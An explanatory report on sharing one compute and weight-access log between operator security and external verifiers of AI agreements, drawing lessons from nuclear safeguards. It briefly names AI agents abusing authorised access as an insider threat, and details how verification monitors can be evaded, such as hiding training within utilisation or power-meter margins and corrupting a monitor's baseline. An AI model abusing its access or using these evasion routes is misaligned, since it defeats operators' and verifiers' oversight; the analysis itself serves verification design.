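# Whether one record of AI chip use and weight access can serve both company security and outside verification

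## The two logs, their two readers and what each reader needs

Companies that build advanced AI systems train them on large groups of specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever holds that file can run the model. The operator, the company that runs the chips and holds the weights, keeps a log for each. The compute log records which AI chips exist, where they are, and which jobs ran on them, for whom and for how long. The weight-access log records who or what read, copied, moved, decrypted or deleted the weights, and when.

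Operators keep these logs mainly to catch thieves, both outsiders and insiders. The insiders may be people or AI agents who abuse their authorised access against the operator's wishes. The same facts also interest verifiers, which are outside parties such as regulators, auditors or other states that check whether the operator follows the rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and counts the amount and allocation of computing power among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. A single record for both uses would avoid the need for a second set of instruments, but the verifier would have to rely on a record written by the operator it suspects.

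### A file read at night

In an invented but ordinary example, a chip fails at 02:03 and halts a training run that uses several hundred others. At 02:14 the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, restarts training. The run reads its latest checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and continues from there.

Interruptions and restarts are common. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 chips that had 17 failures in 55 days, with automatic restart attempts typically 11 minutes apart. It also cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, during the far larger training run for Llama 3 405B. Many of these interruptions will have come at night, and restarting a run requires reading the weights.

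A security team still has to check when a checkpoint is read to recover a run, because this looks much like theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint as both the recovery mechanism for a long run and a portable copy of the model. The team asks which credential requested the file, whether the scheduler or a person started the job, and whether the file went only to the chips assigned to that job. It also checks egress, which is data leaving a protected network or building. The weights of the most advanced models run to terabytes, according to the research organisation RAND (2024), so stealing them requires a lot of egress. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for unusually large downloads from the store of model files and matching them with spikes in outbound traffic.

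A verifier would start with different questions, such as whether the operator declared this training run, and how many chips the restart used and for how long. The verifier would also check whether the job that started at 02:14 was the same one that stopped at 02:03, but would have little need for the name on the credential.

Where the file went can matter a great deal, though, if the rules cover running models as well as training them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitoring inference, the running of a trained model, means monitoring every instance of it, and suggests keeping the weights in a few physical locations with security that another party can verify. Under a rule like that, the operator's security team could close the case on a copy sent to an undeclared building if the chief executive had approved it, but the verifier would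 still count the transfer as a violation.

### Where the entries come from

Each log combines records from several sources. For the compute log, the scheduler records each job, the account that ran it, the chips it used and its start and stop times. The chips add telemetry, which is automatically sent measurements such as temperature, power draw and how busy each chip is; Lablup drew on 751 such metrics. Some chips can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of their identity, configuration and software. An inventory lists the chips' serial numbers and locations. Cloud providers also have billing records that show how many chip-hours each customer bought. An operator that trains on its own chips may have no such billing records, so this check on the other records may be missing at the companies a verifier cares about most.

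Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out how a cloud provider could turn these sources into one figure per customer. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into the model's own necessary operations. A hypothetical chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, would do 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Utilisation is the uncertain figure in this calculation. Under this proposal, a provider that can't measure it may assume a default or infer the total FLOP from power consumption. Compute accounting uses such totals to compare what the chips could have done, or what instruments measured, with what the operator declared and a verifier checked.

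Telemetry also gives some indication of what kind of work a job is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports classifiers that used signals such as power, network bandwidth and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads the training over several providers, and power readings alone can't distinguish training from other work, such as a climate simulation.

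The weight-access log draws on other equipment. Storage systems record which account read, copied or deleted which file, and how many bytes moved. If the operator encrypts the weights, key servers (the machines that hand out decryption keys) record who received one. Door controls record who entered the rooms that hold the disks. RAND defines five security levels by the strength of attacker each could stop, and the higher levels call for more monitoring. Level 2 calls for keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, level 3 for monitoring sensitive interactions for insider threats, and level 4 for meticulous logging of physical access and hardware protection for the monitoring logs. These entries may not exist by default. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI cloud service always logs administrative activity but logs access to data only if the customer has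 switched that on.

For the invented night, an extract from the two logs might look like this. Every value is made up.

| Time | Source | Entry | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:03 | Chip telemetry | Chip in node 41 stops responding; job T-118 halts | Compute |
| 02:14 | Job scheduler | T-118 restarts on 480 chips; spare node 62 replaces node 41 | Compute |
| 02:14 | Key server | Key for checkpoint C-907 released to T-118's service account | Weight access |
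| 02:14 | Storage system | T-118 reads C-907 in full, 2 TB; hash 7b1e… matches the 01:30 save | Weight access |
| 02:31 | Door control | Badge 2207 opens storage hall B | Weight access |
| 06:14 | Usage ledger | 480 chips × 4 hours = 1,920 chip-hours booked to T-118 | Compute |

The security team would look at the 02:31 line and ask why someone entered the storage hall seventeen minutes after a full read of the weights. Perhaps a technician came because of the dead chip. The verifier would skip that line, add the last line to thousands like it and compare the total with what the operator declared.

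The string 7b1e… is the start of a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always yields the same code, any change to the file yields a different one, and nobody can in practice recover the file from the code. The match shows either reader that the job resumed from the checkpoint saved at 01:30, without revealing the weights. If the operator gives the verifier the hash early, it serves as a commitment, which means the operator can't later change the record unnoticed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a training service built on this idea. The provider sends its client hashes of intermediate results, and the client later picks which stretches of the training to check. The design treats unaltered records and honest training as separate properties. Comparing hashes reveals whether anyone altered the stored data afterwards, but not whether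 the provider did the training honestly in the first place, because a false entry can be hashed too.

### What each reader needs

The table gives verifiers three columns, because a record that satisfies a domestic regulator may be useless to a rival state.

| | Security team | Domestic regulator | Hired auditor | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected party | Outside thieves and insiders | The operator | The operator, which may also be the client | The operator and its government |
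| Size of event that matters | One copy of the weights | Chip use above a legal threshold | A mismatch between records and the agreed standard | Thousands of chips for months |
| How quickly | Before the copy gets out | Within a reporting period, perhaps half a year | At each audit | Before a forbidden run finishes |
| Detail needed | Names, credentials, files, destinations | Totals per customer or run, with raw entries on demand | Samples of raw entries | Proof of the totals, with as few secrets as possible |
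| Who responds | The operator's own staff | The regulator | Whoever receives the audit report | Other parties to the agreement |

The two readers differ most in the size and speed of the events they need to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly because checking smaller uses would require more intrusion and more precise methods. Company security also has to detect the copying of weights, which can take seconds. On Lablup's cluster, restarting jobs read from storage at about 150 gigabytes a second on average, so an illustrative 2-terabyte file would take around 13 seconds to read. Getting the copy out of the building takes longer, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends rate limits and content quotas on outbound channels, which slow it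 further. Even so, a half-yearly report would come far too late for company security.

The verifier checks the log less often, so the operator has to store it for longer. Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report twice a year. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days unless the law requires longer. Those logs hold prompts and responses rather than records of compute use, but an operator that also deleted its compute log after 30 days would have lost about five months of each six-month period by the time the verifier asked for it.

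The two readers also tolerate different amounts of error. Baker and colleagues concede that running a model on a small scale could fall within the margin of error of sensors outside the chips. A verifier whose rules concern large-scale use can accept that, but a security team can't dismiss even one unexplained copy of the weights as measurement error.

Of the three verifiers, a domestic regulator has legal powers over the operator and usually also wants to keep foreign thieves out. An auditor has whatever access the contract or the law provides. Avellar and Grunewald want accredited auditors to do much of the checking for the US export-control agency, which is short of money and modern technology. No accreditation system exists yet. If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

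A rival state is in a much worse position. It has no legal power over the operator, and it must also suspect the host state, the government with authority over the operator, which may side with the operator against it. The operator also has good reason to show a rival as little as possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of a trade-off between transparency and security, because even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. A complete weight-access log would be more sensitive still, since it would show where the copies of the weights are and who can open them. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier run its tests through protected technology, for instance on a trusted cluster. This is a small, physically guarded set of computers where both sides allow checks on confidential records, and from which only a little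 information, such as a pass or a fail, can leave.

A verifier also has to worry about hidden data centres, which mostly don't concern a security team. An operator that hides a data centre will leave it out of the compute log, so the verifier can't find it by checking the log's entries, however carefully. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared chips as a separate task from checking the use of declared ones.

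There is still some reason for optimism about sharing, because the UN board expects hardware built for verification to overlap significantly with what developers need anyway to secure their models. But overlap in equipment doesn't determine who may read what.

### Three meanings of "one record"

People who want one record for both readers can mean three quite different things, and the later sections test all three.

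A single record may mean that both readers open the same file. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype of this sort. An engineer submits a training job, the system records hashes and signatures during training, and a verifier checks the resulting record. Sharing one file is simple, and the operator can't give the two readers different accounts. But a rival state would see everything the security team sees, unless the security team accepted a log with few enough details to show a rival.

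They may instead mean one capture and two views. Capture means recording an event at its source, as distinct from storing, reading or judging the record. The scheduler records the restart once. The security team then sees the account and the exact time, while the verifier sees 1,920 chip-hours under a declared run. The half-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose would work this way, since providers would compile them from allocation logs and bills they already hold. A common capture can be useful when its readers trust each other. On Lablup's cluster, five organisations shared one monitoring pipeline and used it to trace a storage bottleneck together. But they were looking for a fault, not for cheating. When the verifier suspects the operator, the capture itself is the weak point, because tampering there would make both views wrong without making them disagree.

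Or they may mean two independent captures that somebody compares, one from the operator's log and one from an outsider's instrument. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using the data going in and out of a cluster as evidence of compute use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current feeding GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, and fitted a statistical model to permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is tolerable in an experiment but would be a nuisance if it held across thousands of chips. The two captures are also not wholly independent, because the model is fitted to a recording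 of the operator's declared work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble.

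## What nuclear accounting shows about sharing one record

Nuclear plants have long kept one set of accounts for both their own security and outside verification. A plant that handles plutonium or enriched uranium has to know where every batch is, partly to prevent theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, needs many of the same figures. But the IAEA also has to consider that the plant and its government may be cheating together.

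*Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) quotes an early US government assessment that national and international controls would use many of the same techniques, since both have to detect missing material. Designers of a national system could assume that a plant's managers would follow government policy, so any theft would probably be small and involve only one person or a few. Designers of an international system could not assume this, because the government's policy might be to divert the material.

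The two systems nevertheless start from the same measurements. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) recommends that each plant design one accounting and control system to meet both its security goals and its duties under safeguards, the IAEA's name for its checks on states. The state then draws on its plants' accounts to report to the IAEA. The template for these arrangements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), written for states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have no nuclear weapons. It requires each state to run a national accounting system, and requires the IAEA to make full use of that system and avoid duplicating its work. A technician can therefore weigh a batch once for both the plant's ledger and the state's report.

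### The balance and its margin of error

Plants divide their floor space into material balance areas. These are zones in which staff can measure everything that comes in, everything that goes out and everything that is there. At the end of each period, often a year, the staff measure the stock and compare it with the books. The gap is the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

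"Receipts" here covers every increase, including plutonium that forms in a reactor, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including measured waste and radioactive decay. For example, a plant might start the year with 400 kg of plutonium, record 8,000 kg of receipts and 7,900 kg of shipments, and find 470 kg at the end. According to its books, it should have 500 kg, so 30 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether 30 kg is alarming depends on the kind of plant. If the plant only stores sealed, numbered items such as fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero, and staff should investigate anything else. If it handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, some gap is normal, because every measurement has an error and some material stays behind in the equipment. The gap can even be negative, meaning the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

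The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives the error expected when a plant closes its balance as 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, which is the separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. These are standard deviations, which describe the typical size of the error, so the error in a given balance can be larger. For the illustrative plant, 1% of 8,000 kg is 80 kg. The glossary also defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. The typical error in this plant's annual balance is therefore ten times the significant quantity, and the missing 30 kg is well within that error.

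Another illustrative calculation shows how little the annual balance could detect on its own. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds a level that an honest plant would exceed one year in twenty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that level is about 132 kg. A state that took 8 kg would then have about a 6% chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 5% if it had taken nothing. It would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 95%.

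A plant can improve on this by closing its balance more often. If the 1% error also held over shorter periods, 33 balances a year would each have a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, and the plant would usually detect a theft of 8 kg within one period. But there would be one or two false alarms a year even if nothing were stolen, and a thief could spread the 8 kg over many periods. Frequent balances also require staff to estimate how much plutonium is inside pipes and tanks while the plant is running.

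According to Kikuchi, US developers designed the forerunners of this method, near real-time accountancy, for domestic control, and several Japanese plutonium plants now use the method for international safeguards. He recommends using it for security again, to catch insiders who steal small amounts over time.

The accounts can also reveal faults that involve no wrongdoing. Kikuchi recounts how long-term monitoring of differences between the amounts shipped and received revealed a leak of plutonium solution at THORP, a British reprocessing plant. Finding such faults gives an operator its own reason to keep accurate accounts, at least while it has nothing to hide.

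### Catching a thief and catching a state

Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs argue in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security* that material under international safeguards is not necessarily secure against theft, although some governments assume it is. They begin by comparing whom each system is meant to guard against. A plant's security system is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and dishonest employees who act without the state's authority, while safeguards are meant to detect wrongdoing by the state itself.

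Thieves and states would take different amounts of material at different speeds. A security system has to detect the removal of grams quickly enough for guards to recover them. Safeguards have to detect the diversion of a significant quantity before the state can turn it into a weapon. Larsen and colleagues put the time available for this in months, which is a fair summary, though it varies with the material. The IAEA estimates in its glossary that making weapon components takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

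Security teams also want many small balance areas, so that when there is a gap they know which room to search and whom to ask. The IAEA can work with a few large areas because it doesn't do the searching. Larsen and colleagues point out that it only has to make a statement about the state's inventory and activities, so it might treat a whole site as one area.

Large areas also save inspectors work, because the sample they need doesn't grow in proportion to the stock. For example, if 1% of the items in a store are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the store holds 10,000 items or 100,000. Getting the same assurance about each of ten separate stores of 10,000 would take about 3,000 checks. The drawback is that 1% of the larger store is 1,000 bad items rather than 100.

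Plants can serve both their security team and the IAEA by putting small accounting areas inside large ones. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes*, a 2019 guide, notes that a plant may need to do this where it holds larger quantities or more attractive material. A shipment from one small area is a receipt in the next. If both areas record the same figure, the two entries cancel, and the gaps in the small areas add up to the gap in the large one. The illustrative 30 kg gap might consist of 4 kg in one area, −9 kg in another and 35 kg in a third. The security team would start with the third area. The IAEA might need only the total, and nobody could work out the three figures from it.

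According to Larsen and colleagues, the biggest difference is in material control. Accounts mostly reveal a loss after it has happened, so plants add measures that make theft difficult or expose it immediately. A two-person rule ensures that nobody is alone with the material. Employees can enter only the areas their jobs require, detectors at the exits pick up plutonium, and locked cages or heavy packaging slow a thief down. Safeguards don't supply these measures. When states negotiated the 1972 template, the IAEA held that control of nuclear material was exclusively the state's responsibility.

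Plants apply similar rules to the accounts themselves. In an example from the IAEA's 2015 guide, one employee weighs a container and another independently records the result. Under the IAEA's 2019 guide, no one should both handle material and update its accounts. The guide also calls for reports that identify every person who enters or changes sensitive data, and it treats the accounts as sensitive information, open only to staff who need them. These rules would make it hard for a single dishonest employee to steal material and hide the loss.

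These rules give much less protection if the plant's management is dishonest. The 2015 guide makes the accounting manager independent of the departments that process the material, but the general manager still has ultimate responsibility for protecting it. A general manager acting on government orders could tell both the person who weighs the material and the person who records it what to do. From the IAEA's point of view, separating their duties mainly prevents theft and honest mistakes.

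Larsen and colleagues conclude that a good domestic security system provides most of the infrastructure a state needs for reporting to the IAEA, while a system built only for that reporting will typically fail to meet the state's own security goals. This is the professional judgement of three specialists from the IAEA and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who offer no costs or case studies to support it. But the logic of the balance areas supports it, because a plant can add up detailed records but can't recover the detail from a total. If the same holds for AI, it would make sense to start with the log that the security team needs and derive the verifier's figures from it.

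### What the inspectors measure for themselves

A state could hide a diversion of nuclear material by falsifying its records, replacing missing items with dummies or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, all of which the IAEA's glossary lists as methods of concealment. An inspector who checked only the records would be unlikely to detect these methods, however carefully the plant had protected the records from its own employees.

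The IAEA's 1972 template therefore requires verification to include independent measurements and observations. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then weigh containers and take samples for analysis. They also check the plant's instruments, for instance by having staff measure a reference sample whose contents the IAEA already knows. The IAEA can use these results to make its own estimate of the material unaccounted for. The state's accounts save inspectors a great deal of work by showing what should be there and where to look, but inspectors still have to check that the material is there.

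Inspectors don't have to measure everything, because the template provides for random sampling. The glossary gives an example in which inspectors count all the fresh fuel items and make further checks with a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect. Even that chance offers some protection, because a state can't know in advance which items the inspectors will pick. The template lists deterrence through the risk of early detection as an aim of safeguards, alongside detection itself.

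Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and surveillance equipment such as cameras. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container since the last inspection, so inspectors may not need to measure the contents again. Plants use their own seals in much the same way to guard against theft, but the IAEA's 2019 security guide covers only the plants' seals and expressly excludes those the IAEA uses for safeguards. Keeping the two separate makes sense because a plant that issues its own seals could replace a broken one, and an inspector would have no reason to trust the replacement.

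The best-known test of these methods came in North Korea in 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the site. Plutonium-241, one of the forms of plutonium in used fuel, decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so its quantity shows roughly how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to several operations over several years, and the waste didn't match the declared plutonium, so North Korea had apparently made more than it had admitted.

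This result depended on physical evidence that was separate from North Korea's declaration and that the state could not easily alter. Checking the declaration for internal consistency could not have produced it. The measurements indicated that undeclared plutonium existed but did not establish how much. The IAEA asked to visit two sites that it believed held waste from the earlier work. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

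In the same decade, the IAEA found undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some states that had already accepted full safeguards, according to its glossary. Until then it had concentrated on declared plants. It responded with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model protocol that gave it additional legal powers. Better bookkeeping at the declared plants would not have solved the problem of undeclared locations, just as a perfect compute log would not reveal a hidden data centre.

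### The conditions that made sharing work

Nuclear accounting depends on a conserved substance. A kilogram of plutonium that leaves one building has to turn up somewhere else, and where nuclear reactions create or destroy material, physicists can calculate the change and staff can record it. This lets inspectors compare records from different places. If one plant reports shipping 100 kg and the next reports receiving 95 kg, someone has to explain the other 5 kg. To go unnoticed, a false entry at one plant therefore needs a matching false entry at another, or a false measurement. AI chips can be counted in a similar way, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original unchanged.

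Inspectors also need something they can measure independently. A sample of plutonium has the same composition whichever laboratory analyses it, and it retains evidence of its past for years. Once chip use or file access is over, however, an outsider may have little evidence besides the operator's record. Sharing the record would then be riskier than it is at a nuclear plant, unless the verifier had installed its own instruments beforehand.

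Measurement in turn requires a legal right of access. A state that signs an agreement on the IAEA's template accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It may object to particular inspectors, but if it keeps refusing them, the IAEA's governing board can take up the matter. The board can also demand urgent action during a dispute. It can act if the IAEA is unable to verify that no material was diverted, even without proof of diversion, so a state can't clear itself by keeping inspectors out.

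North Korea's refusal shows the limit of such a right, since the IAEA could not force its way in. But the agreement made the refusal a breach that other governments could respond to. No comparable agreement between states covers AI, so an operator could turn away a foreign inspector without breaking any promise.

States also accepted inspection because the secrets at risk were limited. The template allows the IAEA to ask only for the minimum information it needs. The IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may not pass what it learns to other states, apart from specific information that its board needs. Inspectors can examine particularly sensitive plant designs on the state's premises without taking copies. A state can also ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves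 it. The duty to protect secrets has lasted, and the UK government (2018) repeated it for commercial, technological and industrial secrets in the preamble to a safeguards protocol.

Such promises are easier to keep because knowing how much plutonium a plant holds reveals fairly little about how the plant works. They have also rarely had to cover the most dangerous secrets. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have voluntary arrangements, and the IAEA has to plan for the possibility that one of them might withdraw material from safeguards without telling it. A state without nuclear weapons may also take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as powering a submarine, and the IAEA then receives no classified information about that use.

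An agreement on advanced AI would have to work between the states that already have the most capable systems. These states would be more like the five nuclear powers than like the states for which the IAEA wrote its template. The weights they most want to protect would be in the same buildings as the chips an inspector came to count.

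## Accounting for chip use

Chips are the easiest input to AI development to account for. Baker and colleagues compare six resources by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is, and only high-end chips do fairly well on both. Training data and algorithms take up so little space that an inspector could easily miss them. Researchers are easier to count, but they also do other work, and other people can learn their skills. Data centres need a lot of electricity, but so do many factories, and cooling water is not specific to AI. Counting something specific to AI also lets the verifier avoid inspecting unrelated activities.

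Chip use is measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The verifier adds up the chip-hours a site used, subtracts those that declared jobs account for, and works out whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run. This resembles the way nuclear plants account for nuclear material, except that chip-hours cannot be measured after the fact.

### The steps, and who already takes them

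The accounting takes five steps. A security team that looks for unauthorised jobs already does part of the work, though for a different purpose.

| Step | Security team | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Count and locate the chips | Keeps an inventory, mainly to notice missing hardware | Needs evidence that the inventory leaves nothing out |
| Measure active chip-hours | Reads the chips' own telemetry | Needs measurements that the operator can't alter |
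| List the declared jobs | Checks that each running job has an authorised owner | Needs the number of operations in each job, but not the owner's name |
| Check a sample of jobs | Examines jobs that look odd | Confirms that randomly chosen, ordinary-looking jobs did what the operator declared |
| Compare the totals | Can usually do without this | Can't reach a conclusion without this |

Security teams look for secret cryptocurrency mining, for example. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that Gangwal and colleagues detected it in 2019 using computers' built-in performance counters. A team that finds a mining job can stop it and look for the culprit without knowing how many operations the whole site performed that month.

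Cloud providers already come closest to comparing totals, because they charge by the hour. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which a provider would add up each customer's jobs and check the sum against the chip-hours it billed. Providers would probably also have to share information, since a customer could split a large job among several of them. These checks would help catch a dishonest customer but would do little against a dishonest provider, which keeps both the job records and the bills.

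### Counting chips and hours

The simplest scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no chips are removed. Governments could do this immediately, but only with physical access to each other's data centres.

Chips could instead prove their location remotely. A chip exchanges messages with servers in known places, and the servers time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. This would reveal only the chip's general location, which a host state might find easier to accept than a visit. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip from somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify* identifies this as the main security problem and concludes that chips would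 probably need better protection against tampering first.

The verifier also has to decide which sites are small enough to ignore. Developers normally train their largest models in a few big data centres, but an operator that wanted to break an agreement could spread a training run over many small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that might contribute to such a run, and suggests that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

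Inspectors could examine a sample of chips rather than all of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how many they would have to sample under an early proposal for monitoring chips. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would save a hash of the model weights held in the chip's memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the inventory, which would show whether the operator had secretly sold any. They would then check the chips for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to provide the record of a training run that could have led to those weights.

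In one of Shavit's examples, the owner of 100,000 chips spends a year on a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP. At the peak speed of an H100, a chip made by Nvidia, this would occupy 314 chips, or 0.314% of the total. Each of them has a 95% chance of having saved at least one hash in the previous 30 days, so inspectors would find evidence on about 0.298% of the owner's chips. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those, they would need

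log(1 − 0.90) ÷ log(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 inspections a year.

This guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size, because weights saved before a run reaches the limit aren't evidence of a violation. Shavit also estimated what it would take to detect runs of this size anywhere in the world. If there were ten million chips, more than five times the 2022 stock, and each was three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year. That would take 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

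The proposal's weak point is its firmware. Owners also use these chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to identify which jobs to record, so some chips would have to be exempt. By 2023, owners had also bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues instead consider sensors outside the chips, which a verifier could add to existing data centres.

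Sensors make active chip-hours fairly easy to measure. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors might also have to look for power cables and backup generators that bypass the meters.

Working out what the declared jobs did takes more effort, because a scheduler records hours rather than operations. The verifier could calculate the number of operations from the declared model, data and code, or count them while re-running parts of the job under confidential conditions. For jobs unrelated to AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move them to other kinds of chips, or that the two sides could agree on a way to check them.

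### Assuming that jobs ran efficiently

The verifier now has a number of hours on one side and a number of operations on the other. Baker and colleagues describe three ways of comparing them. The simplest is to assume that the operator used its chips efficiently:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is again the main uncertainty. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of job, the hardware and the quality of the engineering. They say developers commonly achieve about 50% in training.

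As an illustration, suppose an operator runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 2.16 × 10^8 chip-hours, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the operator declares all of it. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, however, it will calculate that the declared work took only 1.73 × 10^8 chip-hours. The remaining 20% of the operator's chip-hours would seem unaccounted for, equivalent to 20,000 chips running for all 90 days.

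The verifier could avoid this false alarm by assuming the operator reaches 40%. But if the operator's engineers reach 50%, they can finish the declared work in 80% of the expected time, leaving enough spare hours for about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the European Commission may amend that figure. The spare hours would be enough for seven such runs, but not quite enough for one run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold under a US executive order in force from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025.

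In general, the room for hidden work is

Hidden operations = peak operations over the whole period × (utilisation reached − utilisation credited)

The peak for the illustrative site is 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so each percentage point of error in the utilisation estimate could hide 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to know the site's utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points. At a site ten times as large, the margin would be about 0.13 points. This method can therefore rule out a hidden run that takes up a large share of a site, but it is much less useful for enforcing a fixed threshold at a very large site.

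Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high utilisation, so that operators can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than expected. To limit false alarms, the verifier would use a figure that operators can achieve in practice, and could help less efficient operators reach it. Between rival states, this help would be a politically awkward transfer of technology, but they argue that the gains would be limited because training already commonly reaches about half of the theoretical maximum.

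A security team can mostly ignore errors in utilisation because it works job by job. If 500 chips are running a job that nobody authorised, the team should investigate, however efficiently the job is running. An employee who hides private work inside an authorised job is harder to catch, but the team can read that job's code.

A verifier has to establish that the declared jobs needed all the chip hours booked to them. Checking who authorised each job isn't enough, because the operator may have authorised the hidden work too. A 20% error in accounting for those hours may therefore not hinder a security team looking for a thief, but still prevent the verifier from determining whether the operator broke the rules.

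### Estimating operations from power

A verifier could estimate how many operations the chips performed without guessing utilisation. It would measure the energy the chips used, multiply it by the number of operations a chip can do per joule, and compare the result with the declared number of operations.

Chips often do more operations than a model needs, which complicates the accounting. During training, it can be faster to recalculate an intermediate result than to fetch it from memory. The verifier would have to limit how much recalculation the operator could claim. Baker and colleagues say that allowing none would make training considerably less efficient. Inference wouldn't have this problem because it doesn't normally involve recalculation.

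The energy needed for each operation also varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The energy depended mainly on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it arranges them. Even within one 16-bit format, it varied by a factor of two. The same meter reading could therefore come from a small number of energy-intensive operations or a much larger number that use less energy each.

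Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to calculate how much hidden work a power meter could miss, assuming that the declared work really ran and that the verifier knows its number format. Hidden work has to stay within two limits. It can't use more energy than an honest operator might have needed, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, their measurements give roughly

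Largest hidden share = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h)

The energy limit rises with h because more declared work makes the expected energy use less certain. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power a chip draws apart from its calculations. The time limit falls with h because a busier chip has less unused time. Its factor of 2 comes from the A100's ability to do twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

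The two limits meet when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. At that point, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. An operator might not be able to reach this worst case. But in a test on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of its capacity without using more energy than an honestly declared job might have.

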